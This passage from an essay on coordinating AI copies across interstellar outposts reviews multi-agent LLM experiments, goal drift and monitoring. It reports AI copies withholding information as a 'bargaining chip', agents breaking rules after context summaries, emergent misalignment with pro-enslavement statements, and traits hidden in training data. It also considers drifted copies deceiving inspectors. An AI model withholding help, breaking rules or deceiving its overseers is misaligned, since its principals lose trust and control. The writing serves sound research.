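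Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how many messages a new colony could exchange with its home galaxy before expansion cut them off. Let *R* be the colony's distance, measured on a map that expands with the universe, and *v* the speed of the ships as a fraction of the speed of light. The journey uses up *R*/*v* of the 16.6 billion light-years and each message uses up another *R*, so the number of messages *n* satisfies

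*R*/*v* + *nR* = 16.6 billion light-years.

NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy not gravitationally bound to our own group, is about 6 million light-years away. A colony there could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, counting each direction separately. A colony in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70. If ships travelled at nearly the speed of light, seven-eighths of the final civilisation, by volume, could never send a message home. Gravitationally bound galaxies, including the Milky Way and Andromeda, would not lose contact in this way.

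Copies in groups of galaxies that had lost contact would have only their original plan and whatever news had arrived in time. They would also have much less to coordinate, because they could no longer send ships to the same star or attack each other. If the goal adds up what happens in each place, their interdependence *k* is then zero, and the lack of contact doesn't make the outcome worse. Under other goals, the best choice for one group can still depend on what another chooses. If the goal favours variety, for example, two groups that can't see each other might both choose the same way of life. The founders could prevent this by giving each group a different list of options before it left.

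## How well do copies of one AI model work together today?

Current AI systems provide a partial test of how well copies cooperate. The owner of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can run as many copies of it at once as their computers can handle. Researchers set up these copies as agents, which can use tools, send messages and work through many steps without human help, and give several of them a shared task.

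Such instances are not goal-identical, because each one's goals depend partly on the text it receives. In some of the experiments, each instance received a different request. Even instances given the same instruction may not all follow it. Their messages also arrive within seconds, so the experiments don't test the effects of light delay. The experiments are most useful for showing which problems remain among nearly identical agents that can communicate at any time.

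### Pooling scattered facts

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether agents tell each other what they need to know. In one task, four agents choose which of three places to send people to in an emergency. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is almost up to the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two each know something about a supply truck and a fire that counts against the tunnel to East Town. North Hill is the right answer, but no agent can work this out without the others' facts.

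HiddenBench tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

The agents could use the facts, and nothing suggests that they had different goals. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in its first message, the score for groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7% to 92.6% on a sample of 18 tasks. Without this rule, groups did poorly because agents agreed on an answer before sharing the important facts. Telling agents that their information differed helped only a little. A short procedure raised the score on the same 18 tasks to 80%. Each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong before the group could vote.

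Human groups make the same mistake. On three of the tasks, they chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents did worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks, so this is weak evidence about the effect of group size.

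Outposts would know from the start that each sees different things. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to this in *The Collaboration Tax*. Two copies of one model each saw half of a puzzle, knew the other had the rest, and exchanged messages until they had an answer. The researchers compared their score with that of one copy that saw the whole puzzle. The difference between the scores is Marschak's measure of what a team loses by dividing information among its members.

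Across 11 models and 32 tasks, the weakest models lost about half their solo success when paired. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best models lost some. Pairs of GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1, while pairs of the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35. Agents in failed pairs invented facts that neither had seen, didn't ask for what they lacked, didn't combine their two halves of the information, or accepted an answer without checking it. Adding an instruction against each of these faults recovered about 38% of the loss. These are failures of communication and skill, and the trend across models suggests that more capable models will have fewer of them.

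### Copies that withheld help

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found something much closer to an agency cost when they put ten copies of one model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each copy held some of 100 pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to finish a task. A public list showed which copies held each piece. Copies could ask for pieces without penalty, and a copy that sent a piece also kept it. The researchers told every copy to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

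Simple software that always asked, answered and submitted finished 204 tasks. Teams of OpenAI's o3 finished 34. To find out why, the researchers automated each half of the exchange in turn:

| Model | Tasks finished, as a share of the software's total | With requests automated | With answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
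| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The o3 teams did very well when software answered every request, so they knew how to ask for information and use it. They did badly when their only task was to answer requests. In their private notes, 39% of entries mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Such notes may not show what drives a model's choices, but they fit what the copies did.

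Each copy had its own revenue figure and could see the others', and some models seem to have pursued their own revenue despite the instruction. If so, each copy had the agent-relative goal "my revenue", which made the ten copies competitors. This doesn't count against the argument for goal-identical copies, which requires identical goals, but it shows that giving copies of one model the same instruction isn't enough to meet that condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such reasoning under the same instruction, so the problem comes from particular models rather than from copying itself.

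### Two agents changing one program

Programming is a harder test, because two pieces of code that each work alone can fail when combined. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave each of two agents a feature to add to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on its own copy of the program, but could message the other at any time. Pairs of GPT-5 agents or of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features.

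The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines and never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures and traced them to three causes:

- In 42%, an agent carried on as if its partner weren't doing what it had clearly said it would do.
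- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to share information or left questions unanswered.

The broken promises look more like incompetence than disloyalty. In one case, an agent said it had finished some code, but the code was missing from the combined program. Khatua and colleagues suspect that the agents fail to rely on each other partly because of their training. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, since users may try to mislead them, but an agent that can't see its partner's work has to trust its partner's reports. Copies that knew they had the same goal would have better reason to trust each other.

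Success also fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four, on 46 tasks. If each agent added another feature that had to work, some of this fall would be expected even without coordination problems. If features failed independently, 68.6% for two would imply about 47% for four, so coordination would account for only the drop from 47% to 30%.

By September 2026, better organisation had closed the gap between pairs and single agents on part of this benchmark. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lets agents make their own working rules. On 47 tasks, one instance of Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times and a pair using the system succeeded 28 times, whereas ordinary pairs did worse than one agent. The two-task difference could easily be luck, but dividing the work no longer made the pair do worse than a single agent. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the benchmark's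 652 tasks as broken, so the original success rates were probably too low for both pairs and single agents.

Newer models still fail when the requests are harder to reconcile. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two instances of Claude Opus 4.8 requests from different users. Some pairs of requests clashed. For example, one user might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another might want it in descending order, and each agent would rewrite the same line. Other requests were complementary, but the agents had to agree on how their parts would connect. The table shows how often the combined program satisfied both users:

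| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Each knows the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Best messaging arrangement | 32% | 77% |
| Each sees the other's request and is told to solve both | 56% | 83% |
| One agent works after the other | 54% | 77% |

Missing information seems to explain most of the loss, since agents that saw both requests did nearly as well as one agent. But those agents were also told to solve both problems together, while the others each served one user, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing more from the benefit of sharing an aim. Poor communication played a part too. Agents with a message channel usually discussed the right subjects, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't carry it out.

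Having the copies work in turn, rather than at the same time, recovered most of the loss and used hardly any more computing. Outposts could rarely do this because each handover would take years.

Opus 4.8 was not the strongest model available even in June 2026, when two other Claude models scored higher in R&D World's chart *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Stronger models may coordinate better than these results suggest.

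### Sixteen instances and one bug

Larger teams have completed real projects. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes one that the company published in February 2026. Sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates a program into instructions a computer can run, in two weeks for just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could build Linux, a widely used operating system.

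The instances had no manager and no way to message each other. An instance claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder. If two claimed the same task, the software made the second choose another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each instance could take a different one.

This approach stopped working when the instances tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was one enormous task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen instances achieved no more than one would have. They shared the goal of a working compiler and could all fix the bug, but nothing led them to different parts of the problem. Identical copies with identical inputs would likewise all choose the same repair job.

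Carlini solved this with GCC, an existing compiler known to work. For each test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler handled the rest. If the kernel failed, the bug had to involve Claude's share of the files. Instances could now work on different bugs in different files, and eventually their compiler could handle every file. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took further tests.

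The project is encouraging for outposts because the instances needed so few messages. But the claim files worked only because every instance could see the same folder almost at once, which would be impossible for outposts light-years apart. It was also a person who noticed the problem and redesigned the tests to divide the work, so the project isn't evidence that the instances could have reorganised themselves.

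### When does a team beat one copy?

Dividing work among agents helps with some tasks but not others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

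On financial research, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 35% to 63%, because its members could search different sources at the same time. Planning tasks in the game Minecraft have steps that must be done in order, and on these a single agent scored 57% while the teams scored between 17% and 35%. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. A team split finding the recipe and checking the supplies between members, and used up its budget on messages.

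Extra agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could succeed more than 45% of the time, though the statistical model behind this finding explains only about 37% of the variation in results. *TeamBench* (2026), a later study that gives agents separate roles, found a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points from working as a team, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 2.2.

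Newer models' performance drops less as teams grow. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of agents that act in a physical setting, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. In the R&D World chart, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8 on a benchmark of computer tasks when working alone and 91.9 in a mode that uses several agents, though extra computing might explain a gain of that size.

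All these comparisons are between a team and one agent that can do the whole job. A civilisation with many outposts can't use one agent for everything, because no single agent can be at every star. The Minecraft result still supports making each outpost as self-sufficient as possible.

### Do groups of AI agents need institutions?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that large groups of AI agents will need lasting roles and rules, just as a courtroom relies on well-defined roles for judge, attorney and jury, whoever fills them. They think correcting agents one at a time, as much of today's training does, cannot work for billions of agents. They also want groups to deliberately use disagreement, and AI systems with different values to check one another.

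The experiments give good support for roles and rules. Claim files kept Carlini's instances from duplicating work, and a fixed order of discussion helped the struggling groups in HiddenBench. *Relic* tested whether rules still help after the members who made them have gone. While building software, teams of agents developed rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changed code that others relied on. Du and colleagues then gave those rules to new agents working on a different product. The new teams' software passed 25.4% of tests with no inherited rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

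Enforcement therefore helped agents that had no evident reason to cheat, perhaps because it caught honest mistakes, which goal-identical copies could also make. In the main experiment, teams with their own enforced rules completed 19.8% of the required groups of tests, compared with 14.1% for similar teams without them. However, they used about 70% more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

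Disagreement among copies can raise or lower a group's accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23% to 49%. The same change cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89% to 31%, because its groups had already been sharing their facts well.

None of these experiments tested the proposal that AI systems with different values should check each other. Evans and colleagues have in mind cases where the two sides start with different interests, such as a labour department's AI auditing a company's hiring software. The nearest evidence comes from Yadav and colleagues, who offered copies a small payment for each piece of information they sent. The payment nearly tripled the output of the o3 teams, whose copies had been withholding help. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 already helped each other, and with the payment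 Gemini's output rose by only 1% and Claude's fell by 5%.

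## Do copies keep the same goal as they learn, and what checks does that take?

Carlini's sixteen instances worked together for two weeks, but copies at an outpost would have to keep the same goal for centuries or longer. Damage to the hardware that stores the goal could change it, and so could what a copy learns. Either would be goal drift, a change in what a system pursues that its original version would not endorse. Engineers know how to deal with hardware damage, but preventing drift caused by learning is much harder.

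### Protecting a goal from damage

The simplest protection is to store several copies of the goal and go by the majority. Suppose each stored copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption in a century. A vote among three fails only if at least two of them are corrupt, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

With five copies the chance is about 0.001%, and every further pair makes failure roughly thirty times less likely.

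The copies also need active repair because stored information decays, as Gács (1986) noted of unreliable computers. If nobody repairs the three copies for 10,000 years, each has a 63% chance of corruption and the vote fails 70% of the time, so a single copy would be safer. If a machine compares the copies every century and overwrites any that disagree with the majority, the risk of a failed vote over 10,000 years is about 3%, or 0.1% with five copies. More efficient codes do better still. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a theorem that, for long enough messages, a fixed proportion of extra data can make errors as rare as anyone likes.

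Calculations need protection too, because a mistake in one step can spoil every later one. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), von Neumann proposed doing each step several times and correcting the result before starting the next. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, so a trillion-step calculation needs only twice as much hardware per step as a million-step one. The components that make the corrections can also fail, so the method works only if each component's error rate is below a certain threshold, as *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) explains.

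All these figures assume that errors strike independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance per century of an error that corrupts every copy at once:

| Stored copies | Chance that the vote fails, independent errors only | With a 0.1% chance of a common error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Adding copies can't lower the risk below 0.1%. If the common cause is a meteor, the outpost can keep its copies on different planets, but distance doesn't help if the cause is a flaw in the original AI, since every copy has it. Identical copies given identical facts will all vote the same way, whether they are right or wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests taking votes among AIs with slightly different backgrounds. This makes the vote more informative, but the voters' goals may also differ more.

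### How learning can change a goal

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but it doesn't stop a correctly running program from changing its own goal.

If a copy's goal were stored in a file that learning never touched, error correction would at least keep the file intact. Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that anyone could easily separate the values of a large mind from the rest of it. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the same concern, because human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and AGI may be similar. Today's language models have no such file. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold both what they know and how they tend to behave, so training meant to change one can change the other.

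*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an agent can drift from its goal as it learns, without any malfunction. A customer service agent keeps records of past cases, which show that refunds go with good ratings. It starts offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. The agent is right that refunds please people, but in practice it now pursues good ratings instead of its employer's interests.

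Storing a goal in a separate file would preserve its words, but what they refer to could still change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical AI that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its goal may refer to nothing in its new model of the world.

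One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal by the AI's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its model of physics changes. De Blanc rejected this because the signal only stands in for the results people care about, and the AI might tamper with it. Copies would also be competitors from the start, because each would pursue its own reward signal.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal from the old model into the new one. In the test case, an AI believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program looked for the translation that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. It matched the ends of the two corridors almost perfectly, so the AI still wants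 to stand at the right-hand end. It matched the middle of the five places to the second and third of the old ones with about equal probability. If the goal had been to stand in the old third place, the same translation would have given full value to the new fourth place and about half value to the new third.

The method suits only small, simple models. It also started its search from random points and found several different answers, so de Blanc ran it ten times and reported the best one. Two outposts that made the same discovery separately could therefore adopt different translations and end up with different goals, even if every machine worked properly. To make this less likely, the founders could install the same search procedure, with the same starting points, in every copy. They could also translate the goal before launch into any new models they could foresee.

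### Goals that models receive as text

A language model's goals come partly from its weights and partly from the text it has been given. Experiments have found drift in both.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave models a written goal and then tried to distract them from it. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and had to pursue either high profits or low emissions, while it received news reports and emails favouring the other aim. Drift was scored from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible). Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when they were simply told to maximise profits. Adding that this was their one and only goal lowered the scores considerably.

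In another version, the models had to pursue profits for a while so that they could cut emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a wrong investment in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold. The models generally drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the models were imitating their earlier behaviour, since meaningless filler of the same length caused much less drift. An outpost that spent two centuries mining and building before turning to its founders' goal would face the same test on a much larger scale.

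Newer models resist this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the models took over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, and were given its whole history, many continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across settings. Results varied considerably between runs, and a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the situation.

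A written goal can also disappear when an agent summarises its history, which it has to do on long tasks to make room for more. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents from seven model families a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. They never did so while they could see the rule, but after one summary they broke it 30% of the time. In the main analysis, agents never broke a rule that was kept in the summary, but they broke one that was left out in 38% of cases. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that agreed not to delete any emails without approval, then deleted ten after summarising its history.

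Which model wrote the summary mattered most in Chen's tests. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from a DeepSeek model's summary. Storing the rule separately from the history and reinserting it after every summary reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. These results support storing an outpost's goal separately and never relying on a predecessor's account of it.

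### Goals that training changes

Chen also found that summaries did little to weaken norms that developers had trained into the models, such as not revealing secrets. Violations of these norms rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 50 for arbitrary company rules. But further training can change goals stored in the weights.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, including statements that AI should enslave humans. Before this training it had given none. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked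 for it, for example for a class on security. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to show.

This shows that a small lesson can change behaviour far outside its subject, but nobody would deliberately teach an outpost to write flawed code. Shao and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary learning. When they let a programming agent collect strategies from its own past work, without changing its weights, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. They also tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they had created, and all had become less safe.

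Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates change substantially with the choice of judge. Some evidence suggests that preventing misalignment during training works better than correcting it afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity common to harmful training in four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but editing the weights afterwards did not remove the tendency.

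AI copies may be especially prone to picking up misalignment from each other's data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers, then removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. After they trained an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the lists, about 10% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in control models. Traits passed in this way only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. Copies of one original would all meet that condition, so an outpost that trained its AIs on a drifted neighbour's data could pass the drift on to them, even if it filtered the data carefully. Reading such data seems to be safer than training on it. In a test with preferences for particular animals, models that only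 had the numbers as input did not pick up the preferences.

Correct copying and correct processing clearly aren't enough to keep behaviour fixed in current AI systems. But these experiments don't show that learning must change an AI's goals, because the models were never goal-identical copies and some of the training was deliberately harmful.

### Which remedies would work at an isolated outpost?

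Shulman's remedy of frequently replacing copies with fresh ones from a saved state suits short tasks, but an outpost has to learn for centuries, and a fresh copy knows nothing about the place. Suppose it needs *c* years to catch up, and drift costs an extra fraction *h* of yearly output for each year since the last reset. Resetting every *T* years then costs an average of

*c*/*T* + *hT*/2

of a year's output per year, which is smallest when *T* = √(2*c*/*h*). If *c* is 1 year and *h* is 0.0002, the outpost should reset its copies every 100 years and will lose 2% of its output. Once there is so much history that catching up takes four years, the best interval is 200 years and the loss is 4%.

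This calculation assumes that a reset removes all the drift. Menon and colleagues' results make that doubtful, because the fresh copy has to catch up by reading what its predecessor left behind. The outpost could reduce this risk by keeping the original observations as well as the conclusions the predecessor drew from them.

A second remedy is to keep the experienced copies and check them against the stored original. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the research organisation Forethought's summary of a longer paper, compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. The original can run at the outpost, so the check works at any distance from Earth. But after 500 years the original will understand little of what it has to judge until someone explains the situation, and that explanation may come from the copies it is checking.

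*AGI and Lock-in* proposes waking many copies of the original, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them discuss how to brief the others. If their verdicts depend on the order, something has gone wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests two other signs of drift. One is that the experienced copy's aims plainly contradict the original goal as written. The other is that a fair summary of those aims would convince a less informed copy that the experienced one had broken a rule it never wanted broken. These tests should catch random drift well, but they are weaker against drift that has also affected the outpost's records, because every briefing would draw on them.

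Copies with less exposure to new ideas can also supervise those with more. In one of the paper's examples, an AI researcher spends a long time on a problem, and copies that have spent much less time on it must approve each new design. Supervisors could look for changes in the researcher's internal workings without reading the arguments that caused them, and so avoid being persuaded. This requires tools that can interpret those workings. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such tools could eventually have them.

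Tests might miss a drifted copy that behaves well except in situations its testers could not fake. *AGI and Lock-in* gives two examples: anything hard to produce but easy to recognise, such as the factors of an enormous number, and anything that takes a very long time to unfold. The second makes this limit matter more as an outpost gets older. If a copy has 300 years of real experience, its testers would need a great deal of resources to simulate another 300 years that would convince it.

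Central interpreters are too far away to help, so an isolated outpost would need its own, and two outposts' interpreters could come to disagree.

The most promising arrangement combines several of these methods. The outpost would teach each new skill to a spare copy first, test that copy, and pass on the skill only if the copy's goal seemed unchanged. It would reset every copy whose work didn't need long experience and put fresh copies in charge of the rest. The outpost can do all of this without a message from Earth. But if the arrangement fails, others elsewhere may not be able to tell, because the outpost writes its own reports.

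### Monitoring for a new reason

These remedies are monitoring costs in Jensen and Meckling's sense, but at an outpost they would serve to detect whether copies that began with the right goal still have it. The Hudson's Bay Company, by contrast, watched men who had wanted beaver for themselves all along. The claim that an organisation of copies needs no monitoring is therefore true only while the copies are new.

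Monitoring loyal copies should still be easier than monitoring people. A loyal copy wants others to catch any change in its goal, because an undetected change would harm that goal. It will report its doubts, answer questions honestly and accept a reset, whereas Geyer had good reason to hide his furs. This cooperation ends once the copy's goal has drifted, because the copy can then gain by deceiving its inspectors. They would have to detect and punish disloyalty, as they would with people.

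*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could easily afford constant surveillance. In 2022, chips that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's computing power rented for about $10 an hour, and prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If AIs greatly outnumber people, giving each person an AI guard would take only a small part of all computing power. But that estimate is for AIs watching humans. An AI supervising another AI may need as much computing power as the worker it supervises, in which case giving every worker its own supervisor would take half of the total.

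A smaller ratio might do. If each supervisor watches ten workers, each senior supervisor watches ten supervisors, and so on, supervision takes about 10% of all computing. This share doesn't rise with the number of outposts or, since the supervisors are on the spot, with distance. So Finnveden and colleagues are probably right that a civilisation could spare the resources for the checks, and a constant 10% would not stop it from growing. It is much less certain that the checks would work. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could more likely than not practically eliminate internal drift, and later experiments give little reason for more confidence.

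### When news of a drifted outpost arrives late

Even rare failures add up across a large civilisation. If a million outposts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting in a century, about a hundred will drift every century.

Suppose a copy's goal drifts at an outpost 20 light-years from its nearest neighbour. Even if its messages reveal the drift at once, the news takes 20 years to arrive, and a force travelling at 90% of the speed of light takes another 22. If the outpost doubles its industry every ten years, that industry will be nearly five times as large when the force arrives as when it set out. The copy may also hide the drift by sending reassuring reports, in which case no force will come.

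Effective enforcement would therefore have to happen inside the outpost. Shulman suggested that governments that distrust each other could police a treaty with inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side. The governments would let these teams send only short public messages and would regularly return them to saved states. Founders could put similar teams in every outpost before launch. To be useful, a team would need the power to stop the other copies and restore them from the stored original without asking anyone. Its members would need checks of their own, since an inspector whose goal had drifted could use that power to do great harm.

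Neighbours can impose some sanctions on a suspect outpost without a fleet. They can refuse to send it anything valuable, and Cloud and colleagues' results suggest they should also avoid training on its data. These measures take effect years late and do little to an outpost that can support itself.

A fleet's usefulness depends on how hard it is to conquer a star system. Forethought suggests that defenders might have a lasting advantage. In that case, a drifted outpost would be almost impossible to remove, but it couldn't take over its neighbours either. If one outpost in a million drifted to a different goal, the civilisation would lose about a millionth of what it values, and many expeditions to recover the outpost would use up more than that. The sensible response would be to accept the loss, as the Hudson's Bay Company did with Geyer's beaver. If attackers had the advantage instead, loyal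 outposts could retake what they had lost, but a drifted outpost would threaten all of them.

### Would the fastest expanders take over?

An outpost whose goals have drifted can do more damage if there are still empty stars to settle. Shulman's paper on superorganisms cites Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) for the worry that competition among colonisers would favour those who spent almost everything on expanding faster. Over many generations of colonies, such colonisers would reach most of the stars first and leave little for anything else.

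Natural selection of this kind needs differences that colonies pass on to their own colonies. Perfect copies would have none, but drift would supply them, and at a frontier even a small difference in speed matters. Suppose loyal outposts are expanding along a broad front, and one on the front drifts and founds a line of colonies that spreads 1% faster. By the time the loyal front has advanced 100 light-years, the faster line has reached everything within 101 light-years of where it began. By Pythagoras's theorem, this includes a stretch of the front extending

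√(101² − 100²) ≈ 14 light-years

to either side. After 10,000 light-years, it extends about 1,400 light-years each way. The loyal colonies behind the front may be quite safe, but a growing share of new territory goes to the line that drifted.

The loyal copies' best defence is to expand as fast as anyone can. If their goal slows their probes by one part in a trillion, as Shulman estimated, they would lose only about 0.014 light-years of the front in each direction over the same 10,000 light-years. Drifted colonies gain a real advantage if loyal ones stop at each star to build what their goal calls for. Loyal colonies can delay this building until the race is over, provided the race doesn't use up the matter they need for it. If speed requires burning most of the matter at every star, they must either expand more slowly and lose territory or burn much of what they wanted to build with.

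*AGI and Lock-in* predicts that selection will be weaker among AIs, because systems with different final goals might be equally skilled at gaining resources. Even then, a system that wanted only to expand would have an advantage over the others. Selection at the frontier would end when no empty stars remained in reach, so the risk is greatest during settlement rather than in the trillions of years that might follow.

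### Cells, copies and cancer

Bostrom compares a superorganism's members to the cells of a body. Those cells need policing even though they all descend from one fertilised egg and share almost all their genes. Their common descent lets them cooperate so fully that many die for the good of the whole, but the body still needs extensive defences against cancer, in which a cell acquires mutations that make it multiply at the body's expense. Its descendants inherit the mutations, and the fastest-growing ones tend to take over the tumour.

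Copies have some advantages over cells, because digital error correction is far more accurate than DNA copying and an outpost can check its members against a stored original. But they have to learn, which is a disadvantage. Cells also change their behaviour in response to their surroundings without damage to their genes, which is how a liver cell and a nerve cell can have the same DNA. They do so, however, within a range that evolution has tested over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a copy at a distant star would learn things that no earlier copy had learned.

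Larger bodies also need better protection against cancer, because they have more cells that can become cancerous. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while humans have one. Similarly, a civilisation that grew from a thousand outposts to a billion would have to make drift a million times rarer at each outpost to keep the same chance that none of them drifts.

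Bodies fight cancer in two main ways. Damaged cells can repair or destroy themselves, and patrolling immune cells kill many of those that don't. The blood carries immune cells around the body in about a minute, but a patrol between stars would take decades. Outposts would have to rely mostly on copies checking themselves and accepting deletion if they find that their goal has changed.

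## What is given up to keep a goal fixed?

The surest way to stop copies from drifting is to stop them from changing, but then they can't improve. How much improvement they lose depends on what the founders fix.

The Hudson's Bay Company's goal was to make money for its owners. It also had an interpretation of that goal (how to weigh a dividend now against a larger one later), minds to pursue it (the Committee and its governors), and a plan to buy beaver and ship it to London. In the nineteenth century, hatters turned from beaver felt to silk. If the company had fixed its plan and not only its goal, it would have gone on collecting furs that few people wanted instead of being free to sell something else.

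The founders of an outpost could fix the same four things, adding them one at a time:

| What the founders fix | What copies can still change | What the latest restriction gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The final goal | Interpretation, minds and plans | Second thoughts about the goal itself |
| Also its interpretation | Minds and plans | Sensible answers to cases nobody foresaw |
| Also the mind that pursues it | Plans | New skills and better designs |
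| Also the plans | Nothing | Adapting to local conditions |

To prevent drift, founders accept rigidity, meaning limits on learning, redesign and reflection. Each limit removes options, so apart from its effect on drift it can only make the goal harder to achieve. Rigidity therefore hinders the goal more the further down the table founders go. Fixed plans are especially wasteful. In the pipe example, two outposts lose 2.00 by making standard pipes and nothing by adapting, even when they have no effect on each other.

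### Can copies pool what they learn?

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that keeping a mind fixed can hinder innovation. If one copy spends thirty years running a reactor and another spends thirty years treating illnesses, there may be no easy way to merge them into a single mind with both sets of skills. An organisation that keeps only one version must then give up some of those skills. Replacing copies with fresh ones after short tasks makes this worse, because each replacement discards what the last copy learned.

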